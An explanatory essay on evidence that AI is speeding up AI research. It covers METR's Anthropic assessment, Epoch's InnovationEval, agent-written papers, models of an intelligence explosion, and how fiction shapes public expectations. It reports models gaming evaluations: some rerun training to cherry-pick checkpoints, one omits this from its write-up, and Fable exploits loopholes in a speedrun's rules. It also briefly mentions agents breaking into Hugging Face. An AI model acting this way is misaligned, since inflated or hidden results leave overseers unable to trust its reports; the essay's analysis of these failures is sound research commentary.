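The uplift barely depends on how easily code can replace other work, because total code output already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. If code were of little use without other work, they would have spent less time coding, and output could have risen eightfold only if AI had sped up coding enormously. That would have freed a great deal of time for everything else. If code could easily replace other work, they would have spent nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour would have produced the same rise in output.

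The answer is stable partly by luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the answer is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, where M is the increase in code. That expression is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8.

The answer is much more sensitive to β. Kwa chose its value because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The basic argument gives an uplift above 2 only if researchers used to spend more than a third of their time coding, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If they spent a quarter of their time coding, the uplift would be about 1.7.

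Kwa's more realistic version assumes that AI helps less with code where mistakes have serious consequences, which lowers the uplift to between about 2.3 and 2.7. He also considered whether the eightfold figure is misleading because AI uses more lines than a person to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by his rough central estimate of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code when output rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level in half a year.

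Researchers may also be writing code that is barely useful, or writing it because it has become fun. A commenter on Kwa's post made a similar point about product development, where people can now test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. This threatens the whole argument, which depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly. If they don't, we can't infer the value of their code from how much of it they write.

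Others at METR disagree with Kwa, whose central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. Nate Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible, but thinks Kwa read too much into a single measure. Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code, which gives an uplift of about 1.6 on Kwa's basic formula. Nobody outside Anthropic can settle the disagreement, because it depends on what the code does.

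Even if he is right, Anthropic's research as a whole would not be going 2.5 times faster, since it also needs computing power. Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that makes research speed proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, researcher uplift would have to reach about 3.5 to double the speed of research. This explains how Anthropic could say in April, without contradicting its staff, that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress.

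### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment in November looked at whether researchers' models were getting better faster, instead of counting what the researchers did. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed them, which included benchmark scores for internal models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts of a future model's results. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

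The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI developed. A guide called *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it combines many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare people who sat different tests. In a common form of the method:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50% on the benchmark. A model two points more capable should score 88%, and one four points more capable should score 98%. A new model can therefore get a sensible capability score even if it has been run on only some of the benchmarks, and two strong models don't look equal just because both get nearly perfect results on an easy one.

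METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. If Anthropic's models had been gaining 10 points a year, for example, an acceleration of 1.9 would mean they were now gaining 19. The estimates, as Bot Mutiny reports them, depend a good deal on the analysis:

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
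| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty that remains once someone has chosen a method. The choice of method matters at least as much, since estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Including unreleased models also changes the result. Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7, and adding more recent internal models raised it to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz.

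METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look greater than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so that including the others distorts the comparison. Anthropic may also have been partly catching up, since a company can improve faster than the field by adopting what others have already discovered, without its own research becoming more productive. For a forecast about the whole industry, 1.4 may be the more relevant number.

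All of these estimates concern well-specified tasks, since those are what benchmarks contain. Models could start improving twice as fast on these tasks without improving any faster at choosing research projects.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, when agents could do very little research. This was roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived and companies put more effort into reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good results. A new training method apparently produced nearly as large an acceleration as the one METR found at Anthropic. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the acceleration at Anthropic comes mostly on top of the earlier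 one.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. The 80% estimate is the part of the report that matters most for recursive self-improvement, but it is also the hardest for readers to check. In her post about the report, Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

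Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. (Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives roughly the same answer.) Before METR's report, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance that by the end of 2028 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The report changed their forecasts a lot, even though they couldn't read its strongest evidence. Afterwards all of them thought a company would probably reach this point in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

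Cotra uses METR's estimate to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become:

1. A model's capabilities depend on better methods as well as on the computing power used to train it. For capabilities to improve twice as fast without extra computing power, the methods have to improve by more than that, perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast once she allows for uncertainty about AI's share.
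2. Finding better methods takes both people's work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, work has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. Cotra's rough estimate for today is an uplift of about 10.

She points out that this agrees surprisingly well with the figure of 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in October. But that poll has all the weaknesses of self-reports, and her own figure depends heavily on the model she chose. Under the formula that Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt, making researchers only about 2.6 times as productive is enough to make research go 1.7 times as fast. METR's public figures are therefore compatible with researchers being either 2.6 or 10 times as productive, which are very different situations.

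### What Anthropic redacted

METR wrote that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and most of the evidence for acceleration other than AECI. Readers therefore learn that METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but not which obstacles it considered or why it dismissed them.

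Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, since METR based its conclusions on both. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. The redacted evidence therefore probably doesn't include a single decisive result.

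METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table lets readers see which parts of an argument depend on trust, even though they can't test those parts themselves.

### What outsiders can check for themselves

Outsiders can check released models. Epoch publishes scores with uncertainty ranges, such as 154 (151.5 to 158.4) for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. METR also tests public models on skills that matter for AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results and adds that these skills are getting harder to measure, which will make it harder to notice if progress speeds up again.

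Results from public models also arrive late. METR (2026) observed in a July note on measuring research agents that progress in capabilities becomes visible only once somebody has built a more capable model. If AI is already speeding up the early stages of research at Anthropic, part of the effect will appear only in later models. METR's estimate is therefore partly testable. If it is right, Anthropic's public models should keep improving unusually fast during 2027, though the test won't work if the company doesn't release its best models.

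OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about its researchers' daily habits, but its September report contains nothing like AECI. Readers therefore know that OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, but cannot check its claim that progress is faster. OpenAI says that it and other companies should be required to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly. A legal requirement to do so would help only if someone outside the company could check the figures.

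Google DeepMind is even harder to judge. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. That figure covers all of Google, including people who maintain products such as search and maps, and it has the same weakness as Anthropic's 80%. Outsiders can't use it to tell whether Google DeepMind's research has sped up as much as Anthropic's, or at all.

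Chan and colleagues propose measures that companies could collect without revealing how they train their models, such as how many researchers they employ and how those researchers spend their time. Data on time use would be especially helpful because Kwa's table implies that Anthropic's researchers now spend anywhere from 17% to 95% of their time on coding, depending on how well code can replace other work. Even a rough figure from the company would rule out most of that range.

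## Whether faster research leads to research without people

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code. Both figures concern work that people have already defined, such as passing a benchmark or writing a piece of software. To build its own successor, AI would also have to choose what to try and judge whether the attempt had worked, with nobody to correct it.

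In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that AI research without people would not happen in 2026, but that an example might appear "within a year or two". He was most confident about a demonstration with a model well behind the best ones. That would be far easier than replacing Anthropic's researchers, and people scoring his forecast could easily confuse the two.

One company figure comes closer than most to measuring how independently AI works. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper whose authors include Clark and Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic reported in August that AI was completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The rise is startling, but the people providing that supervision still decide what matters. Companies also tend to hand over the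 easiest work first, so the time it took to get from 1% to 26% is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested invention directly with InnovationEval, which gives an AI agent a strong existing training method and tells it to invent a better one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agent has to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop. Epoch then compares the agent's method with one that human researchers had published but the agent had never seen. For this first test, the human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

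GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run one specialised chip for about four months, and had no internet access. Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

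When they got stuck, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which made their results look better than they were. If chance typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average score about a point and a half higher than an ordinary one, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

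For a company that wants research without people, false results are arguably a bigger problem than the low scores. A person can check a result and throw it out if it is false, but a system working alone might base its next experiments on it.

While Epoch was finishing the write-up, the companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad experiments. Neither matched the original paper's results, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper. These models had the idea and still couldn't make it work as well as its inventors had, which is evidence against the common claim that AI can already carry out research and only lacks good ideas.

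The comparison is harsh in that Epoch picked SDPO after it had already succeeded, and most human researchers told to invent something equally good with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably fail too. A score of 15% therefore doesn't mean AI is 15% as good as a researcher. Epoch has also tried only one method so far, and Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

### Two papers and two rejections

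When the founders of the laboratory STABL wrote that reviewers had rejected AI-written papers, they were referring to a different test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when data has changed too much for a model trained on tables of numbers to remain reliable. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

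They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their initial ideas resembled the ones the human authors had started with. What went wrong came afterwards:

- The personas agent had planned up to 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.
- The other agent considered six approaches and had rejected them all within fourteen hours, on the basis of small tests. With more than four days left, it never tried a new one. It wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which one reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".
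- Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Each agent could also send its drafts to AI reviewers. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance and identified many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in the reviews, since a company could train agents to do better if AI can reliably recognise bad research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

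Unlike the models in Epoch's test, these agents reported their failures honestly and dropped attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. One possible reason is that Epoch gave its models a score to raise, whereas a paper has no single number to inflate.

The evidence is thin, as the researchers admit. They studied only two questions. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had nothing to say, and they had less time than the months human authors normally get. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that recursive self-improvement is near. The team took sensible precautions, such as asking twelve colleagues for predictions beforehand. The median colleague gave a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the failure was not very surprising.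 But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, and that didn't happen.

A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software, failed in much the same way, though it found better data. The team couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic limits that model's abilities in frontier AI research. The same limits may have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch's test. If so, outsiders are testing a weaker version of the model than Anthropic's researchers use.

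In both tests, people supplied the research question. The agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) chose their own and produced five finished papers without any research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers at or just below the standard for a workshop, which is lower than for a main conference, and rated their novelty low. One or two sentences describing the research area were enough to change what kind of research the agents did, so whoever wrote those sentences still had a lot of influence.

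### What the companies' data shows about judgement

OpenAI's researchers had to step in during more than half of even the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Suppose half of all six-hour stretches need no help, and each stretch is independent. A task that takes three eight-hour days contains four such stretches, so an agent would finish only about 6% of these tasks unaided. It would have an even chance of finishing a month-long project alone only if it needed help in fewer than 3% of stretches. Real interventions probably cluster on the difficult tasks, so the true figures may be better, but the intervention rate still has to fall a very long way before agents can do research without people.

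OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch's list of research tasks and found that high-level planning was still "a minimal fraction" of it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI was counting text. A decision to cancel a project takes one sentence, while its code might run to thousands of lines. Planning would be a small share of the output even if AI made every decision.

The strongest example on the other side is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna. Sol worked from fairly loose instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. OpenAI said Sol's work saved its researchers several weeks. This is close to the demonstration Clark had in mind, though Luna was a lesser model and people had decided to make it. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's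 81-page system card doesn't mention Sol's contribution.

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement. It went through sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model or the person had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

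Choosing moments when the person went wrong makes the comparison easier for the model, as Anthropic acknowledges. A model that does better at those moments may still have worse judgment than the person overall. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more useful because every model faced the same moments, but with 129 of them, chance alone could move either figure by about eight points. Choosing the next step in a session is also a much smaller decision than choosing which project to start.

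Anthropic's other result is more impressive. It gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Researchers score this by how much of a gap they close:

share recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between how well the weak model does alone and how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. The two human researchers recovered 23% of it after trying for about a week, while the agents, which designed every experiment themselves, recovered 97%. If the weak model scored 60 points and the strong model 80, the humans would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

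The agents also worked 800 hours in total, against roughly 80 for two people working an ordinary week. They used $18,000 of computing, which is still cheap for a research result. Two other caveats are more serious. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and somebody still had to find out whether a good score meant anything. The agents' solution also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

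### Why AI can prove theorems and still choose badly

At first sight, all this is hard to reconcile with what AI did in mathematics at about the same time. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes an account of how Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, prompted Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million reward. A system that can do this without expert help seems unlikely to fail at a conference paper.

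Proving a theorem differs from choosing a research direction mostly in how quickly somebody can tell a good answer from a bad one. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, and a wrong proof does little harm, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and needs only one to work. Nobody can check a research direction this way. It may take months of work and a very large training run to find out whether it was worth pursuing, and sometimes even that isn't enough. People had also decided long ago that the Millennium problems were worth solving. METR adds that even when the prompts are generic, people may have used their expertise to choose the problem, train the model or verify the answer.

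Easy checking is only part of the explanation. METR looked at public records of discoveries up to August 2026 and found a sharp acceleration in software vulnerabilities and a probable one in mathematics. It found no clear acceleration in seven measures of better algorithms, even though most of these are also easy to check. One measure is how quickly competitors can train a small language model. They have cut the time about 700-fold since 2019, but METR could attribute only five contributions to AI, which together made up a fairly small share of the gain.

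METR offers several possible reasons. People have spent far more on using AI to look for vulnerabilities, some kinds of problem may be harder for AI, and the AI companies probably keep their best algorithms secret. If they do, the public record would not show the acceleration inside those companies, where it matters most. METR's figures also stop before the autumn.

Automatic checks can also mislead. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes Fable's attempt at the speed record for training an image classifier. Fable cut the best time by 7.6%, to 1.828 seconds, with a new technique. It also exploited loopholes in the rules, and people had to regrade its work to find out how much of the improvement was real. According to METR's *Notes*, its researchers found in March that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed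 a standard benchmark's tests.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei, thinks AI will progress in AI research as it has in mathematics. He argues that AI has overtaken the best humans within a few years wherever it can practise thousands of times and check its answers, and that AI research has "those same verifiable properties" (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*).

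Patel is right about a large part of AI research, because training speed, running costs and benchmark scores are all easy to measure. But a model with better scores isn't always more useful, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, as the agents' solution to the supervision problem did. A company also can't repeat its largest training runs thousands of times for practice. Patel's argument therefore makes it likely that AI will soon be excellent at improving whatever measure people give it, but it is weaker evidence about who will choose the measure.

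### How a doubling could become an explosion

The previous estimates describe current research, while Ajeya Cotra's calculation is about how research could develop. She starts from her estimate that Anthropic's researchers have become about ten times as productive. That estimate depends partly on how much of the company's progress used to come from better methods.

If methods accounted for a share s of the old progress and AI speeds up nothing else, doubling the total means speeding up the methods by a factor of:

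1 + 1/s

With s at one half this gives 3, and with s at two thirds it gives 2.5, which is the range Cotra considers reasonable.

Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a "time warp bubble" in which Anthropic's researchers live through ten days for each day that passes outside. She stresses that this is different from giving every researcher nine assistants, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She doubts that the company could have sped up its research this much, however many people it hired.

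Then she asks what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up researchers, who then produce better AI sooner. She writes that, taken naively, this implies superintelligence within a year.

A simplified example shows how the time can be so short. Let one step be the amount of progress that used to take a year. At twice the old pace, the next step takes six months. Each step makes AI better at research, so work goes u times as fast, but it also leaves harder discoveries, so the following step needs d times as much work. Each step therefore takes d/u times as long as the one before.

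| Assumption | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step takes half as long as the last (d/u = 0.5) | 6 months | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 12 months |
| The same, but every step takes 50% longer | 9 months | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 18 months |
| Each step takes 25% longer than the last (d/u = 1.25) | 6 months | 7.5 | 9.4 | 11.7 | No limit |

In the first row, even an endless series of steps fits into twelve months. Real progress would run into shortages of chips and electricity long before completing such a series, but it could go very far first. In the last row, progress gets slower even though AI speeds up research at every step there too. Both rows start from the same doubling, so we can't tell from METR's finding which is right.

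The middle row illustrates a point from Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, which argues that a shortage of human-written data would make every step harder by about the same amount, delaying an explosion without preventing it. That is correct if the added difficulty is constant, but if it grows with each step, it raises d and can change the outcome in the first row to the one in the last.

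### Limits on the loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually very optimistic about technology, thinks the last row is closer to the truth. Naam (2026) estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If so, AI's help would be useful, but it would not lead to runaway improvement. For example, in the simplest kind of feedback loop, if each gain produces another a fifth as large, an initial gain of 100 leads to further gains of 20, 4, 0.8 and so on, and approaches a total of 125.

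Naam argues that AI research has such sharply diminishing returns that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more money and computing, and that better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion in November. They accept that AI progress has accelerated but say that each unit of progress has cost more than the last.

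In September, Naam argued that he saw no sign of progress accelerating, but six weeks later METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. His estimate of the loop's strength depends on an economic model rather than on that observation, so it could still hold, though it deserves less confidence than before. He acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be next. The model comes from METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with seven other economists. The paper presents it as a series of simple models for working out whether to expect an acceleration, so people can reach Cotra's conclusion or Naam's by putting in different numbers.

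Computing power could also limit the loop, depending on how easily researchers' work can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Kwa used for code and other work. Suppose that research depends equally on computing and on work, and that computing stays fixed while AI multiplies the amount of work:

| σ | Research speed with 10 times the work | With 100 times | With unlimited work |
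|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If σ is 0.5, a million AI researchers would only double the speed of research, because they would spend nearly all their time waiting for chips. If σ is 2, the supply of chips would hardly limit them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. According to one of their two models, researchers' work could easily replace computing, and according to the other, it could hardly do so at all. The results differed because only one model accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. Cotra assumes that σ is 1, which is a reasonable compromise but is not based on a measurement.

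*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* concludes that the data behind all such models are weak. There is some evidence that progress in AI software research could reinforce itself, but it is highly uncertain. The post recommends running experiments instead of fitting more curves to past data.

### Lambert's objection

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes about them, accepts much of what the companies say. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind large models within a few years. He also thinks it reasonable to predict that AI will automate some pretraining research in two to three years, at least the parts concerning model design and data selection. That would be between late 2028 and late 2029, not long after OpenAI's target. He thinks industry researchers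 who expect AI to outperform them at their jobs have watched it improve at this engineering and assumed that the rest of their work will follow.

Lambert makes his fuller case in *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects. He argues that an explosion requires a loop that runs without people, gets stronger each time and loses nothing along the way, and he expects friction at every point. Agents are good at improving one number, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a field that tried to automate model design, but it never changed his job.

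He also doubts that companies can make good use of enormous numbers of agents. A researcher may get a lot out of three or four and somewhat more out of thirty, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, puts a limit on this. If AI does a share p of the work n times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast, the whole job goes about 9 times as fast. However fast AI becomes, the overall speedup never reaches 10 times, because people still have to do the other 10% at the old speed.

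Amdahl's law also provides a check on Cotra's estimate. If Anthropic's researchers really are ten times as productive, the work that AI can't speed up must have taken no more than a tenth of their time before. That is hard to believe if choosing projects and interpreting results take as much thought as researchers say they do, unless AI now helps with those too. The last few per cent matter so much because increasing the share of work that AI can speed up from 90% to 99% raises the limit on the overall speedup from 10 times to 100 times, and the limit disappears only at 100%.

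### The assumption that divides them

Naam and Clark disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Naam claims that even fully autonomous research wouldn't cause an explosion. An AI could build its successor alone in 2028, as Clark expects, and that successor could still take longer to build the next one. Conversely, research could become many times faster while people keep choosing the questions.

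The main disagreement about full autonomy is whether skill at work that is easy to check will carry over to work that isn't. Anthropic thinks it might. It argues that AI may learn "research taste" after a period of being bad at it, as it did with explaining jokes and solving riddles. It also argues that taste matters less than people suppose, because big new ideas come years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

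The second argument supports a forecast of faster research. If progress is mostly routine, AI can speed it up enormously without good judgement, as Anthropic says, but people would still supply the judgement. Only the first argument leads to research without people, and the evidence for it so far is modest. Models have become somewhat better at choosing the next step in a session, and AI reviewers can identify the flaws in a bad paper, but the agents that received those reviews couldn't make use of them.

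Lambert expects judgement to remain the bottleneck. He thinks AI will get very good at improving whatever measure people give it, but won't find the new approaches that a different kind of AI would need. His position also has a weak point, because a successor that was merely better, not different in kind, would satisfy Clark's forecast. The companies have been producing better models for years without needing a new paradigm each time.

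The tests so far used models that the companies have since replaced, so they can't settle what AI will be able to do in 2028. Epoch plans to extend InnovationEval, and Kirgis and colleagues want to repeat their test with more papers and stronger models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. An agent that abandoned a failing idea with four days left and found a better one would be stronger evidence for Clark's forecast than another doubling in the amount of code.

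## How films and novels shape what the public expects of AI

Most people have seen a film in which a machine turns on its makers, but few will read a share filing or check whether an AI agent can invent a training method. A 2016 CBS News survey asked about a list of films that included *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*, and only 19% of respondents had seen none of them, according to *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020). The same paper cites a survey in which 58% of people said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. Because that figure includes social media, it doesn't show how much people learn from fiction alone.

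Some people worry that science fiction makes the public too ready to believe AI companies' forecasts, while others worry that it makes the public laugh off real warnings.

### Four stories

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". In the play, a factory sells artificial workers, and a scientist there makes some of them more human. The robots revolt and kill everyone except one builder, then find that they can't make more robots because the only copy of the formula has burned. Jack Clark forecasts almost the reverse, an AI that builds its successor while people are still in charge.

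In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and kills all but one of the crew after learning of a plan to disconnect it. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year, HAL turns on the crew because it has conflicting orders to report accurately and to hide the purpose of the mission. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet becomes intelligent, sees all people as a threat and decides "in a microsecond" to exterminate them. In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his operating system. It and other operating systems write an upgrade for themselves, outgrow their users and leave.

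Three features of these stories come up again and again in public debate:

| Work | A single machine | A sudden awakening | Hostile intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | No, a whole workforce | Partly, after a scientist alters some robots | Yes |
| *2001* | Yes | No | Partly; HAL kills to protect itself and the mission |
| *The Terminator* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Her* | No, many assistants | No, they develop over months | No |

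The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (December 2018) reports that the Terminator is the image much of the British press chooses when discussing AI safety. It gives two commercial reasons why such stories are popular. Conflict holds an audience's attention better than a world where nothing goes wrong, and studios prefer to pay for films that resemble earlier successes.

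### How the forecasts differ from the films

AI companies are forecasting systems of many agents, such as OpenAI's "research lab in a data center", rather than a single machine. Switching off one agent would make little difference, so the familiar scene in which the hero pulls the plug is a poor guide to controlling such a system.

AI is taking over a growing share of the work at Anthropic, and if that share keeps rising, people may never agree on the day when research became autonomous. Clark's forecast also doesn't require AI to be conscious. The public seems to care about this distinction. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that Americans surveyed in 2023 were more concerned about sentient AI than about AI in general. Someone waiting for a machine to become conscious could easily miss the change that the companies are describing.

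The films differ less from what might happen after AI research becomes fully autonomous. On Ajeya Cotra's naive calculation, progress could then compound to superintelligence within a year, which would feel sudden to most people even if no single moment was decisive.

Hostile intent is the least necessary of the three features. The forecasts are about AI doing useful work, and the companies' warnings are mostly about losing control of systems that pursue a goal in ways nobody wanted. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage didn't depend on hostility. HAL, which was given conflicting orders, is closer to this kind of failure than Skynet.

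### Studies that show a link

The Royal Society's report, the best-known work on the subject, summarises four workshops that the society held in 2017 and 2018 with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. It didn't measure how stories affect people. The more than 150 participants, who included scientists, scholars and journalists, concluded that exaggerated hopes and fears could distort public debate, research funding and regulation. They also thought that fear could be useful, because fear of nuclear accidents had helped make the nuclear industry take safety seriously.

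An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the workshops, found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. Members of the public had raised the same theme in the society's earlier discussions of machine learning. This could mean that films shape public fears, but film-makers are also members of the public and may share those fears.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal classified the stories in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), using 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

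- People hope to live much longer, and fear losing their identity.
- They hope for a life without work, and fear becoming redundant.
- They hope that AI will satisfy their desires, and fear that people will no longer need one another.
- They hope for power over others, and fear that the machines will rise up.

Automated research belongs mainly to the second pair, and *The Terminator* to the fourth. In *Scary Robots*, a survey based on these eight ideas, the British public found most of them more worrying than exciting. The survey measured how people felt about the ideas, so it can't show whether those feelings came from fiction.

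The fear is older than the famous films. In the 1940s, newspapers warned that people might become extinct, "victims of their own brain products", according to a blog post from Oxford University Press (2018). HAL and Skynet can't have prompted those warnings, although *R.U.R.* and *Frankenstein* might have.

Horstmann and Krämer (2019), in *Great Expectations?*, came closer to measuring the influence of fiction. They asked 433 people, mostly young and well educated, which fictional robots they knew and what they expected of real ones. People who knew more of the nine villains on the list, such as HAL and the Terminator, were more likely to expect robots to threaten humanity (β = 0.28). A person who knew all nine would score about 0.7 points higher on this expectation than a person who knew none, or roughly one standard deviation. But villains and the other factors in the analysis together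 explained only about 5% of the differences in how much people expected a threat.

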